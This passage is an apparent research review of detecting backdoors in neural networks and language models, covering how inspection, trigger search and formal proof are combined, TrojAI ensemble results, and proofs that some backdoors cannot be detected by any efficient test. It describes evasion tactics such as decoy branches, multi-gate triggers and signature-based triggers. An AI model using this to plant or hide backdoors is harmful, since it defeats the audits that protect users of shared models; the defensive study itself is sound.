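The methods mostly have different weaknesses. Almost any search will miss a branch that only one exact pattern of 20 pixels can trigger, but that branch may be easy to see in the exported graph. Inspecting the graph can reveal an odd branch without establishing that it does any harm. Childress and colleagues report that Protect AI's scanner flagged 57 suspect ONNX graphs on Hugging Face. When their survey appeared in 2025, nobody had publicly shown that an input could trigger any of the dormant branches the scanner had found, so they call these models suspicious. In another passage they call some of the same findings confirmed, which a graph scan alone can't establish. Fifty-seven files are few enough to run a trigger search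 on each one.

Bulut's work on language models shows the same thing on a small scale. The language model flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters when given a summary of the weights, but flagged 41 when given the outputs that had become more likely.

Attackers can combine methods too. The survey's examples include a malicious design that a tampered compiler disguises further, and a malicious branch backed up by light poisoning of the training data. A checker who finds the branch and stops there would miss any effect the poisoning had on the weights.

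However, all three methods have trouble with a large model whose malicious logic is spread over many branches, and running all three does not obviously help. Suppose a backdoor needs three gates to open at once, and each opens on 1% of ordinary pictures. Each gate looks harmless in the graph, and if they open independently, only one picture in a million opens all three. Childress and colleagues suggest future research that would record which parts of the graph are active on real inputs and list the combinations that hardly ever occur. A solver could then look for an input that produces one of them. This would use inspection and probing jointly instead of one after the other.

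The drawbacks in the table's last row are also serious. A graph-comparison tool may read ONNX files, a trigger search may need the model in PyTorch to compute gradients, and a verifier may accept only a short list of operations. Converting the model for each tool changes it slightly, so a result for one version may not hold for another. Without a benchmark, nobody can say how much coverage a pipeline adds for this extra work. The case for combining the methods therefore rests mainly on their different blind spots, not on tests of a complete pipeline.

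Reese and colleagues also conclude from the TrojAI programme that no single safeguard is enough. They recommend that organisations combine careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filtering and monitoring while it runs, and ordinary cybersecurity. Their advice supports combining safeguards in general more than it supports running several detectors on one model.

### In series or in parallel

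The simplest combination is a series, in which a fast test runs on every model and a slower test runs only on the models that the fast one flags. This can save a lot of time, since DFBScanner takes about a millisecond per model while Neural Cleanse can take hours.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a test that could come first in a series. It classifies an adapter without running the model, using only the changes the adapter makes to four attention matrices in a chosen layer. Its developers mostly assume that the attacker has not designed the adapter to evade the test. That assumption matters a great deal in a series, because an adapter that evades this test never reaches the one that needs more computation.

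The alternative is to run the tests in parallel on every model and combine the results. The checker can flag a model if any test flags it, if most do, or only if all do.

The choice of rule has large effects when backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million models have backdoors, that inspection flags 90% of the backdoored models and 5% of the clean ones, and that probing flags 90% and 2%. These rates are invented. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a mistake by one test doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

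| Rule | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that have backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection alone | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Probing alone | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| Both must flag | 810 | 999 | 45% |
| Either may flag | 990 | 68,931 | 1.4% |

If both tests must flag a model, they catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the backdoors and wrongly flag 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of the clean models. If either flag is enough, a backdoor goes undetected only when both tests miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, but only 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% of the clean models pass both tests.

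Running the checks in series, with probing applied only to models that inspection has flagged, gives the same answers as running both on every model and requiring both to flag it, but takes much less work. Probing has to run on 50,850 models instead of a million. At ten minutes per model, that would take one machine just under a year instead of 19 years.

But probing, however thorough, can't catch the 100 backdoored models that inspection missed. The checker can miss fewer of them by setting inspection to flag more models. If inspection flagged 99% of backdoored models and 30% of clean ones, the series would catch 891 backdoors with 5,994 false alarms, and probing would have about six times as many models to examine.

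A vote among three tests can be a better compromise. Suppose a third test, which examines the weights, flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones, and a model is flagged when at least two of the three tests flag it. If the tests' errors are independent, this rule catches 972 backdoors with about 4,400 false alarms. It is also harder to evade than the rule that all tests must flag a model, because the attacker has to get past two tests instead of one.

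### When the tests make the same mistakes

The figure of 999 false alarms depends heavily on whether the two tests err independently on clean models. Suppose that probing still flags 2% of clean models overall, but 20% of those that inspection flagged. Then 9,990 of the 49,950 clean models flagged by inspection also fail probing, ten times as many as before. Only 7.5% of the models that fail both tests have a backdoor.

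In practice, two detectors are quite likely to wrongly flag the same clean model. An unusual training procedure could give a clean model odd weights and also make it easy to fool with a small patch, so that both tests flag it. A natural trojan could also mislead more than one test, and Reese and colleagues found that models can often develop such weaknesses without an attacker's help. Each detector's published error rate would be correct but would not show how often the errors overlap. Measuring the overlap requires running both detectors on the same clean models and counting how often both are wrong.

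Shared false alarms do less harm if either flag is enough to trigger an investigation. The checker would investigate 59,940 clean models instead of 68,931, because more of the false alarms fall on the same models.

When inspection and probing miss more of the same backdoors, accepting either flag catches fewer backdoors and requiring both catches more. If probing missed 50 of the 100 backdoored models that inspection missed, instead of 10, accepting either flag would catch 950 backdoors, down from 990, and requiring both would catch 850, up from 810.

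The two tests can also have much less overlap in the backdoors they catch than independence implies. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 backdoors are in the graph and 500 are in the weights. Graph inspection finds 90% of those in the graph and none of those in the weights. Probing finds 90% of those in the weights but only 40% of those in the graph, because the triggers for the graph backdoors are rare. If the tests' errors are independent among the backdoors in the graph, accepting a flag from either test catches 920 of the 1,000, while requiring both flags catches only 180.

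The main reason to combine methods is that they find different backdoors, so requiring them to agree before raising an alarm loses most of the benefit. Running them in series, with the second test applied only to models the first one flags, has the same defect. A series suits two tests that look for the same kind of backdoor but need different amounts of computation, such as a quick scan of the last layer followed by a full trigger search. A check of the graph and a check for poisoned weights look for different backdoors, so each should be able to raise an alarm alone.

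### Where a proof fits

A verifier's result should not count as one vote among several. If the verifier returns UNSAFE and the trigger it found works on the deployed model, the other tests' results no longer matter. An UNKNOWN result is not evidence for or against a backdoor.

A SAFE answer cancels another test's alarm only if the proof covers what the alarm is about. Suppose a verifier proves that no patch of 3 by 3 pixels works on all of 50 sample pictures. That proof is no reason to dismiss an alarm about a branch that responds to the colour of the whole picture. If a trigger search has found a 3-by-3 patch that works on all 50, the results contradict each other. Either one of the tools has a bug, or the two ran different versions of the model, or rounding has made the real network behave differently from the one the verifier analysed. The checker should find out which before using the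 model.

When the methods are used in series, proof should come after the other tests and be tried only on models that passed them, since there is little point in trying to prove a model safe once a search has found a working trigger. This makes proof unsuitable for screening a whole repository, because nearly every model passes the earlier tests and would then need the most demanding one. It makes more sense for the few models that an organisation intends to use where a failure would be serious. Similarly, Childress and colleagues treat static analysis as a first line of defence and recommend adding dynamic probing for high-value deployments.

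### Passing findings from one method to the next

Running the tests in series or combining them by vote uses only each test's verdict or score. A more ambitious design also passes findings from one test to another. It uses a suspicious branch to direct the trigger search, a trigger to choose a property to prove, and a failed proof to generate a new input to try.

In an invented example, a classifier reads handwritten digits from pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The checker compares its ONNX file with the intended design and finds a branch that the design does not contain. Tracing the branch shows that it reads only a 3-by-3 block of pixels in the bottom-right corner and adds only to the score for the digit 7. In between, it averages the nine pixels, subtracts 0.9, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by 1,000. These steps would reveal the trigger,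 but the attacker has disguised them well enough that the checker knows only which pixels the branch reads and which score it adds to.

The checker now has to find out whether the branch does anything. A search that follows gradients won't help, because the branch outputs zero until the patch's average brightness passes 0.9, so small changes to a grey patch have no effect. Trying random shades of grey is also unlikely to work, since even in the right corner only about one random patch in 940,000 is bright enough.

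Trying patches made only of black and white pixels is more practical. A 3-by-3 patch has 2⁹ = 512 such patterns and can go in 676 positions, so searching the whole picture would mean trying 346,112 combinations. Because the branch reads only one corner, the checker needs to try only 512. Testing each on 20 pictures takes 10,240 runs of the model instead of 6.9 million. Only the all-white patch works, since eight white pixels and one black one average 0.89, which is too low to activate the branch. With the all-white patch in the corner, the branch adds 100 to the score for 7, and the model classifies all 20 pictures as 7.

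This is enough to reject the file. The supplier blames a faulty export tool and sends a replacement, whose graph matches the design exactly. An attacker who knew that the trigger had been found would move it, so proving that no patch in the bottom-right corner makes the new model answer 7 would be too narrow. The checker therefore keeps only the trigger's size and tries to prove that no 3-by-3 patch, in any position, makes the model give the same wrong digit for all of 50 sample pictures.

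The proof fails, and the verifier returns a patch near the top-left corner that makes the model answer 2. When the checker runs the real model with this patch, the model answers 2 on all 50 sample pictures and on 880 of 1,000 new ones, so the patch is not an artefact of the verifier's calculations.

The graph is clean this time, so the weakness must be in the weights. It could come from poisoned training data or be a natural trojan. The checker can return to inspection and look for the neurons that respond to the patch, as Gu and colleagues did with the yellow square. A check like Ex-Ray's, which tests whether the patch only adds strokes that make a digit look like a 2, would then help to tell the two apart.

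When one step's findings guide the next, its mistakes carry over too. In this example, the search of the original file covered only the bottom-right corner. If the attacker had put the branch there as a decoy, with the real trigger elsewhere, that search would have missed it. Checkers should therefore use a finding to choose where to start searching, and widen the search if they find nothing there.

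A hand-over also requires the first method to report something specific. If a classifier takes an adapter's weights and returns a score of 0.93, that score doesn't give a trigger search a starting point. Khilar's method is better suited because it identifies a word. Microsoft designed its language-model scanner around a similar progression. Its researchers asked whether backdoored models behave systematically differently from clean ones, and then whether a scanner could use the differences to extract the trigger with few false alarms. They wanted to assume nothing about the trigger or the hidden behaviour, so the scanner had to find its own starting points.

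### Combinations that researchers have built

An early example is *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Majurski, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Bajcsy and Majurski wanted a simple detector that others could use as a baseline, with computing needs low enough for a phone app. The detector first compares the model's file size and graph with reference values for its network design. A mismatch suggests that somebody has altered the architecture.

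The detector then looks for backdoors in the weights by pruning several copies of the model in different ways and recording each copy's accuracy on a few clean pictures. Pruning here means removing some of the network's convolutional filters (the parts that detect local patterns), setting their weights to zero, or limiting their largest and smallest weights. In the most common version, the detector ranks the filters in each layer by the total size of their weights and prunes a different group from the ranking in each copy.

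If a backdoor occupies some of the filters, accuracy should fall in a different pattern from that of a clean model. Bajcsy and Majurski turn the pattern into a score with a linear formula,

*b*₀ + *b*₁*A*₁ + *b*₂*A*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*A*ₙ,

where *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the accuracies of the *n* pruned copies. They choose the coefficients *b* to fit models already known to be clean or backdoored. A score that rounds to 1 means that the model has a backdoor.

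They used models from the first two TrojAI rounds, half of them clean:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,000 | 1,104 |
| Network designs | 3 | 22 |
| Average accuracy | 69.73% | 82.41% |
| Average cross-entropy loss (guessing gives 0.69) | 0.58 | 0.39 |

In the second round, the detector took an average of 41 seconds per model on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. It met the programme's target for cross-entropy loss on 8 of the 22 designs.

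The improvement in the second round may not be real. That round had only about 50 models of each design, compared with 286 to 395 in the first. For 21 of the 22 designs, the best version used 15 pruned copies, so the formula had 16 coefficients fitted to about 50 models. Bajcsy and Majurski also chose the best pruning settings separately for each design, and they describe no test on models left out of the fitting. A formula this flexible can fit chance differences between 50 models. They acknowledge that having fewer models probably made the formula less certain.

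The error rates are also higher than the reported figures suggest. Bajcsy and Majurski report 8.88% false positives and 8.71% false negatives for the second round. These add up to the overall error of 17.59%, so they must be percentages of all the models. Since half of the models were clean, the detector wrongly flagged nearly 18% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would raise about 177,000 false alarms in the hypothetical repository of a million models.

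These results don't show whether the graph look-up helps, because Bajcsy and Majurski took the reference graphs from the same collections of models that they tested and reported no separate figures for the look-up. They found that file size did not distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. So the accuracy figures effectively measure pruning. To test the combination, they would have needed some models with altered graphs.

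More recent work combining these methods focuses on LoRA adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines poisoned adapters with both behavioural probes and weight scans. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, a November 2026 post by the security company CrowdStrike, presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. Because CrowdStrike is describing its own method, an independent test would be stronger evidence.

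Each pair of methods has at least one working example. Bajcsy and Majurski's detector combines inspection with a kind of probing, the Batch Isolation Checker inspects a graph to prove a property of it, and Pham and Sun's method combines sampling, proof and trigger search. None of these systems runs all three methods on the same model. A less widely known system may do so, since the research is scattered across several fields and companies do not publish everything they use.

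Model size is one obstacle. The networks that Bajcsy and Majurski tested, such as ResNet50, have millions of parameters, while Pham and Sun's full method cleared no network with more than about 50,000. For now, a pipeline that includes a proof about triggers could finish only on very small models. On larger ones, the checker would have to replace that proof with a more limited one, such as a proof that users' requests stay separate.

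## Does combining detectors find more backdoors in tests?

The most extensive tests of combined detectors appear to come from TrojAI. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019. Work began in 2020, and a second phase from 2022 added backdoor removal. Reese and colleagues completed the final report in January 2026. It contains two studies of ensembles, which merge the scores of several detectors into one.

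The results are mixed. In a study of nine rounds of the competition, an ensemble beat the best single detector on new models in only five. A second study merged detectors in a different way for two of those rounds and found a clear gain in both, mostly from mixing detectors built by different teams.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

Each round of TrojAI focused on one kind of model or task. The first four used image classifiers and the next five used models that process text. Later rounds used object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and large language models. In total, the testers trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them.

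Each round had three sets of models. Teams built their detectors using the public training models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the test models private, ran each submitted detector on them, and published the score. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so a team could gradually fit its detector to the unseen test models by keeping whichever changes improved its score. To check for this, NIST also kept a third set private, the holdout models. Round 3 had 1,008 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models, and round 8 had 120, 360 and 360.

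The main score in these rounds was cross-entropy loss, and the programme's early target was 0.345, half the loss that guessing would give.

### Nine rounds of merged scores

The first ensemble study covers rounds 1 to 9, which ran from June 2020 to January 2022. For each round, the researchers took the submissions whose loss on the test models was below 0.44, which gave them 5 to 20 detectors. They counted every submission as a separate detector, even if it revised an earlier one by the same team.

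They merged the scores in two ways. The linear ensemble is a weighted sum of the detectors' scores. Penalised linear regression chooses the weights that best fit models known to be clean or backdoored, but it penalises large weights. This sets some weights to zero, which removes those detectors. The other ensemble keeps all the detectors, condenses their scores into fewer numbers, and feeds these to a support vector machine (SVM), another standard method for learning from examples.

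The table shows the losses. For the test models, it gives only the better of the two ensembles.

| Round | Task | Detectors merged | Test: best single detector | Test: better ensemble | Holdout: best single detector | Holdout: linear ensemble | Holdout: SVM ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images | 5 | 0.303 | 0.189 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | Images | 12 | 0.324 | 0.266 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
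| 3 | Images | 17 | 0.299 | 0.165 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | Images | 10 | 0.322 | 0.156 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | Sentiment | 20 | 0.252 | 0.087 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | Sentiment | 7 | 0.255 | 0.166 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | Finding names in text | 14 | 0.297 | 0.180 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8 | Answering questions | 7 | 0.307 | 0.253 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | Mixed text tasks | 13 | 0.326 | 0.304 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

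On the test models, an ensemble had the lowest loss in every round. On the holdout models, an ensemble won rounds 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and a single detector won the other four. Reese and colleagues write in their discussion that both ensembles also won on round 6's holdout models, but this doesn't match their own figures.

The results differed widely between rounds 3 and 8. In round 3, the linear ensemble's loss on the holdout models was 0.171, compared with 0.293 for the best single detector. A detector would get these losses by giving the right answer a probability of 84% and 75%, respectively, for every model. In round 8, the linear ensemble also had the lowest loss on the test models, but its loss nearly doubled to 0.483 on the holdout models, higher than those of five single detectors. The SVM ensemble's loss of 0.701 was slightly worse than guessing.

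The nine wins on test models are weak evidence, because the merging step had almost certainly learned from those models. In the nine-round study, Reese and colleagues treat only the holdout models as unseen and blame over-fitting for the poor results on them, though they don't quite state that the merging step learned from the test models. In the later study, they explicitly state that they trained on the test models and evaluated on the holdout models. Only the holdout columns indicate how an ensemble would perform on models it had not learned from.

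A smaller problem with those columns is that nobody could have known in advance which single detector or ensemble would do best on the holdout models. A checker would have had to choose from the test results. If we pick the single detector and the ensemble with the lowest test loss in each round, the ensembles still win the same five rounds. But the average holdout loss is about 0.32 for the ensembles and 0.33 for the single detectors, because large losses in some rounds nearly cancel the large gains in others.

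### Why the ensembles were unstable

The best single detector's loss changed by 14% on average between the test and holdout models, compared with 51% for the linear ensemble and 60% for the SVM ensemble. These averages include decreases in loss as well as increases. The linear ensemble's loss changed by less than 20% in the five rounds that an ensemble won, but rose by between 48% and 168% in the other four.

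The losses of the best single detectors also rose by 16% to 42% in those four rounds, but changed by less than 9% in the other five. So the holdout models in rounds 2, 6, 8 and 9 may have been harder, or the teams may have tuned their detectors to the test models. There is some evidence against tuning from other rounds. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reported that several teams had met the target on the holdout models, and concluded that the teams had not collectively over-fitted the test models. Reese and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for three teams' submissions to round 4.

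Whatever the cause, merging made the problem worse. The merging step sets each detector's weight based on its scores on the test models. If a detector behaves differently on new models, its answers get worse and its weight is also wrong. The researchers suggest that more complex ensembles overfit more. Consistent with this, the linear ensemble beat the SVM ensemble on the holdout models in six of the nine rounds.

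A few very confident mistakes may also explain some of the worst results. A linear formula can produce a score below 0 or above 1, which must be brought within that range to calculate the loss. The researchers limited the individual detectors' scores to between 10⁻¹² and 1 − 10⁻¹². If they did the same with the merged scores, a backdoored model with the lowest possible score would have a loss of 27.6. In round 2, with 144 holdout models, one such mistake would add 0.19 to the average loss. Two would account for most of the linear ensemble's rise from 0.267 to 0.716.

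### Lower loss without more backdoors

Both studies report their main comparisons as loss, not as the number of backdoors found, and an ensemble can lower the loss without finding any more backdoors. Suppose a detector gives a probability of 0.7 to models it classifies as backdoored and 0.3 to models it classifies as clean, and is right 95% of the time. Its loss is 0.40. Replacing 0.7 with 0.95 and 0.3 with 0.05 cuts the loss to 0.20, although the detector flags the same models.

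According to Reese and colleagues, many early TrojAI detectors were reasonably accurate but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. A merging step that learns from labelled models can correct these probabilities as well as combine information from the detectors. The nine-round study doesn't separate the two effects, so the ensembles may catch fewer extra backdoors than its gains in rounds such as 3 and 5 suggest.

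### The jury theorem

To explain why merging should work, Reese and colleagues cite a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors make their mistakes independently and each has the same chance, above 50%, of reaching the right verdict, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows. Under the same conditions, if detectors are each right 80% of the time, the majority verdict of three detectors is right 90% of the time, and that of 17 detectors 99.7%.

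Real detectors are not equally good, so the researchers also cite Romaniega Sancho's extension of the theorem, in which jurors vary in ability and better jurors can have more weight. They treat the linear ensemble as a weighted vote of this kind that also counts each detector's confidence, and they expect adding competent detectors to improve it.

The weak point of combining these detectors is that they are not independent. The researchers measured the correlation between the scores of each pair of detectors, where 1 means the scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The average correlation for each set of models was between 0.68 and 0.87, and in every round at least one pair had a correlation above 0.95. Some of those pairs were probably successive versions of one team's detector. In round 2, for instance, every detector the study names came from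 the same team.

Detectors' answers can be highly correlated even if the detectors don't share mistakes, because good detectors agree whenever they are both right. If two detectors give yes-or-no answers, are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their answers will have a correlation of 0.64 on a set of models where half have backdoors. With a correlation of 0.8, they would both be wrong on 5% of the models instead of 1%. A majority vote of three such detectors would be wrong on at least 5% of the models, instead of 2.8%.

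TrojAI's correlations are mostly higher than they would be if equally accurate detectors made mistakes independently, so the detectors probably shared many of their mistakes. That undermines the prediction that a large enough ensemble will be nearly perfect. Round 5 had the most detectors (20) and the lowest ensemble loss, but in round 2 the ensemble of 12 detectors did worse than its best single detector.

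However, correlation between detectors, which Reese and colleagues suggest contributed to the over-fitting, does not explain which ensembles failed. Both ensembles lost in round 6, which had the lowest average correlation of all the rounds, and both won easily in round 7, which had one of the highest. An average over all pairs may be too crude a measure, since a few detectors with different strengths can help even when the rest are near copies.

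### Mixing detectors from different teams

The second study covers only rounds 3 and 6, but it is better suited to showing what diversity adds. It uses a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to combine the detectors.

One tree from round 3 first checks a detector from a group labelled Team A, which gave every model a score of either 0.1 or 0.9. If the score is 0.1, the tree checks a detector from Team C. If that score is no higher than 0.67, the tree classifies the model as clean, and 130 of the 136 training models that met both conditions were clean. If Team A's detector gives 0.9, the tree checks a detector from Team B instead, and a very low score from that detector can still lead the tree to classify the model as clean. A tree can therefore use different detectors for different models, which a fixed set of weights cannot do.

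A single tree fits its training models too closely and often does badly on new ones. The forest reduces this problem by averaging 1,024 trees. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the test models and is limited to a random selection of detectors at each step.

The researchers also looked for small ensembles that did nearly as well as the full set. They measured how differently each pair of detectors ranked the same models, grouped similar detectors together, and took the one with the lowest loss from each group. They compared rankings because the ways a tree can split the models depend only on the order of their scores. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 allow the same splits of four models as 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7. They then removed detectors that contributed little. In round 3, this procedure favoured Team C, whose scores took many different values, so the researchers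 adjusted the selection by hand and added a detector from Team A.

The losses on the holdout models were:

| Detectors in the random forest | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.148 (17 detectors) | 0.203 (7 detectors) |
| Small mixed ensemble | 0.149 (5 detectors) | 0.218 (4 detectors) |
| Team A only | 0.295 (5 detectors) | none eligible |
| Team B only | 0.233 (9 detectors) | 0.280 (4 detectors) |
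| Team C only | 0.380 (3 detectors) | 0.329 (3 detectors) |

In round 3, five detectors from three teams did much better than nine from Team B. In round 6, four detectors, two from each of two teams, did better than four from Team B. So the gain did not come simply from using more detectors. It did not come only from better-calibrated probabilities either, because the forests that used only one team's detectors could also correct the probabilities.

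The forests also did better than the earlier ensembles on the same holdout models. In round 6, a single detector had beaten both earlier ensembles with a loss of 0.296, but the forest with all seven detectors reached 0.203. At least some of the instability in the nine-round study therefore came from how the scores were merged.

To see how much the results depended on particular models, the researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time training on a random three-quarters of the test models and evaluating on three-quarters of the holdout models. The mixed ensembles kept their advantage on average. In round 6, the forest with all seven detectors did badly in 1.2% of the runs, with losses above 0.4 and a maximum of 0.499. The small ensemble, which leaves out redundant detectors, did slightly worse on average, but its loss never exceeded 0.327.

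All the repetitions used the same models, so they do not show how well the forest would do in another round. Running it on rounds 2, 8 and 9, where the earlier ensembles did worst, would be useful, but Reese and colleagues report results only for rounds 3 and 6.

### Which methods did the ensembles combine?

These studies combined detectors without regard to how they worked, so it is unclear whether they tested a mixture of inspection, probing and proof. Records of the method behind each submission exist only for later rounds, but the methods of some earlier submissions can be worked out by matching their scores to results elsewhere in the final report.

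Many of the strongest detectors used trigger inversion. In rounds 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the single detector with the lowest test loss came from a team that included Purdue University, and its loss matches the one listed for Purdue's trigger-inversion method. Similar matches suggest that detectors from Indiana University in round 5 and the research institute SRI in round 4 also used trigger inversion or a related probing method from the same list.

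Detectors that read weights are harder to identify. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) submitted at least two of the seven detectors in round 8, and Reese and colleagues describe its team's method as relying on weight statistics. Their results for that method come from later rounds, but if ICSI was already using it, round 8 combined weight inspection with trigger inversion. The failure of both round 8 ensembles would then be discouraging, although this is only one round, and the forest might have combined the same scores more successfully. ICSI's detector also had the lowest loss on the holdout models, which at least suggests that it added something the Purdue detectors lacked.

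None of the detection methods that the final report describes in detail uses formal verification, though the report discusses mathematical guarantees for removing backdoors. The ensembles also had no reason to include a graph check, because TrojAI planted its backdoors in the weights. Reese and colleagues left out malicious graphs because a buyer could find them fairly easily by comparing a model with its published design. These results therefore provide no evidence on the strongest reason for combining methods, which is that one can find backdoors in the graph while another finds them in the weights.

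The evidence is further limited because the researchers simulated each ensemble from scores the detectors had already produced, rather than running the detectors again. This made it easy to try many combinations, but it tested only the merging of final scores. It could not show whether finding a suspicious weight would help a trigger search, or whether a second detector could confirm the first one's finding.

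Each ensemble's training and test models also came from the same round and had similar designs and triggers. NIST warns on the competition's leaderboard page that a loss indicates performance only on the dataset tested. When Reese and colleagues ran detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from one another's rounds, most did much worse outside their own round, even though all three rounds used image classifiers. An ensemble of such detectors could well have the same weakness.

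The nine rounds also predate the programme's work on large language models. Merging could not have improved the ranking in the April 2024 language-model round, because BAIT and the method based on memorised text each already ranked the models perfectly. A harder set of backdoored language models would be a better test. For future work, Reese and colleagues suggest screening models by their weights and then verifying the results with trigger inversion.

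## Can a backdoor be undetectable to every method in the combination?

For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even a test that reads every weight. A combined pipeline is only a larger test, so it fails too. However, the strongest proofs cover networks of an unusual design, and they don't show that real attackers use such backdoors.

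*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The key lets the company find a tiny change to any application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the model approve it. The company could then sell these changes to applicants.

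### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell whether a given model came from honest training or from the attacker's version of it. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter *n*, which is roughly the length of the secret key. As *n* grows, the gap between any such test's true-positive and false-positive rates must shrink faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*. An efficient detector that flagged 90% of these backdoored models would therefore flag almost exactly 90% of the honestly trained ones.

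When a checker can only run the model and read its answers, the theorem covers any kind of model whose inputs are long enough to hold a digital signature. The trigger is a valid signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. The proof depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same unproven assumption.

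Trigger inversion cannot find this trigger, even with the weights, because that would require forging a signature. Inspecting the model might still reveal the backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a version for current image networks with the signature check in a separate block beside the classifier. Comparing the network's graph with its intended design would presumably expose that block, so a combination of methods could catch this backdoor even though probing would miss it.

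Language models can have backdoors with a similar property. Draguns and colleagues (2024) showed that searching for a prompt that triggers the backdoor can fail even when the inspector has the weights. Kaneko (2026) explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that Draguns and colleagues wrote the trigger check directly into the weights instead of training it in. Such a backdoor might still be detectable, because an inspector could notice something odd in the weights without finding out what it does.

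Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read all the weights is much harder, and the 2022 theorems cover only two kinds of network, both with one hidden layer and with first-layer weights that are random numbers training never changes. The first kind has cosine neurons, and its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The second has ReLU neurons, and its proof assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a random graph. In both cases, the attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a checker who has the training data as well as the weights cannot tell the backdoored network from a clean one.

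The proofs of this result do not cover an attacker who edits an ordinary model after training, so Childress and colleagues' description of it as undetectable editing of a model's weights is too broad.

### Why adding methods does not help

If inspection, probing and verification are each efficient, running all three and merging their results is too, so the theorem applies to the whole pipeline. This holds whether the checker takes a vote, passes findings from one method to the next, or trains an ensemble on thousands of labelled examples.

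The theorem also limits efficient formal verifiers, even if their proofs are always correct. Suppose such a verifier tries to prove that no small change to an input can alter the model's answer. It can never return SAFE for a backdoored model, because the backdoor makes such changes possible. If it returned SAFE for a noticeable share of the honest models, it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. So it can almost never return SAFE for the honest models either. This argument does not apply to a verifier whose running time grows exponentially, but such a verifier would be practical only for small networks.

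### Tests with unlimited computing power

The 2022 theorems don't rule out detection by a much slower test. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) shows that, for one class of deep networks, even a checker with unlimited computing power and access to every weight cannot reliably tell backdoored models from clean ones, because the two are too similar statistically.

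A small difference remains. Suppose, with invented sizes, that the first layer turns a million input values into 100, so it has 100 million weights, drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In an honest model, the squares of the weights add up to about 100 million, give or take 14,000. In a backdoored model, the total is lower by about 100 on average. A test based on this total would be easy to run but would flag backdoored models only about 0.3 percentage points more often than honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can improve on this by more than a roughly logarithmic factor.

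This part of the theorem holds without assuming that any computational problem is hard. The researchers assume that lattice problems are hard only to show that nobody without the secret can exploit the backdoor.

The backdoor is also less flexible than the yellow square on the stop sign, because the attacker cannot choose the model's output. The attacker can alter any input substantially while the output stays almost the same. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this to create false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems.

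The theorem has three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers must not greatly stretch or shrink the differences between inputs. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses. Ordinary image classifiers don't meet the first condition, because training changes their first layer. They usually don't meet the second either, because they condense a picture into a few class scores.

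For their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues used a network that turns a picture of clothing into a long list of features. Its first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The theorem limits the gap between the two detection rates to roughly the square root of the ratio of these sizes (256/784), which is 0.57 here, so it guarantees very little for a network this small. The researchers leave exact calculations for particular sizes to future work.

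### How far the theorems reach

The theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that the backdoors in circulation are undetectable. Most of the backdoors that researchers have used to test detectors are clearly detectable. DFBScanner, for example, distinguished backdoored image classifiers from clean ones with few errors, which would be impossible if the two groups were indistinguishable. But researchers built those models using known attacks, and running detectors cannot reveal how many undetectable backdoors are in public repositories.

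Kaneko gives a reason to think that the most common attack, poisoning the training data with wrong labels, cannot provide this kind of cryptographic protection. Poisoning can install only a trigger rule that the training procedure can learn from labelled examples, and a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure to learn the rule too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

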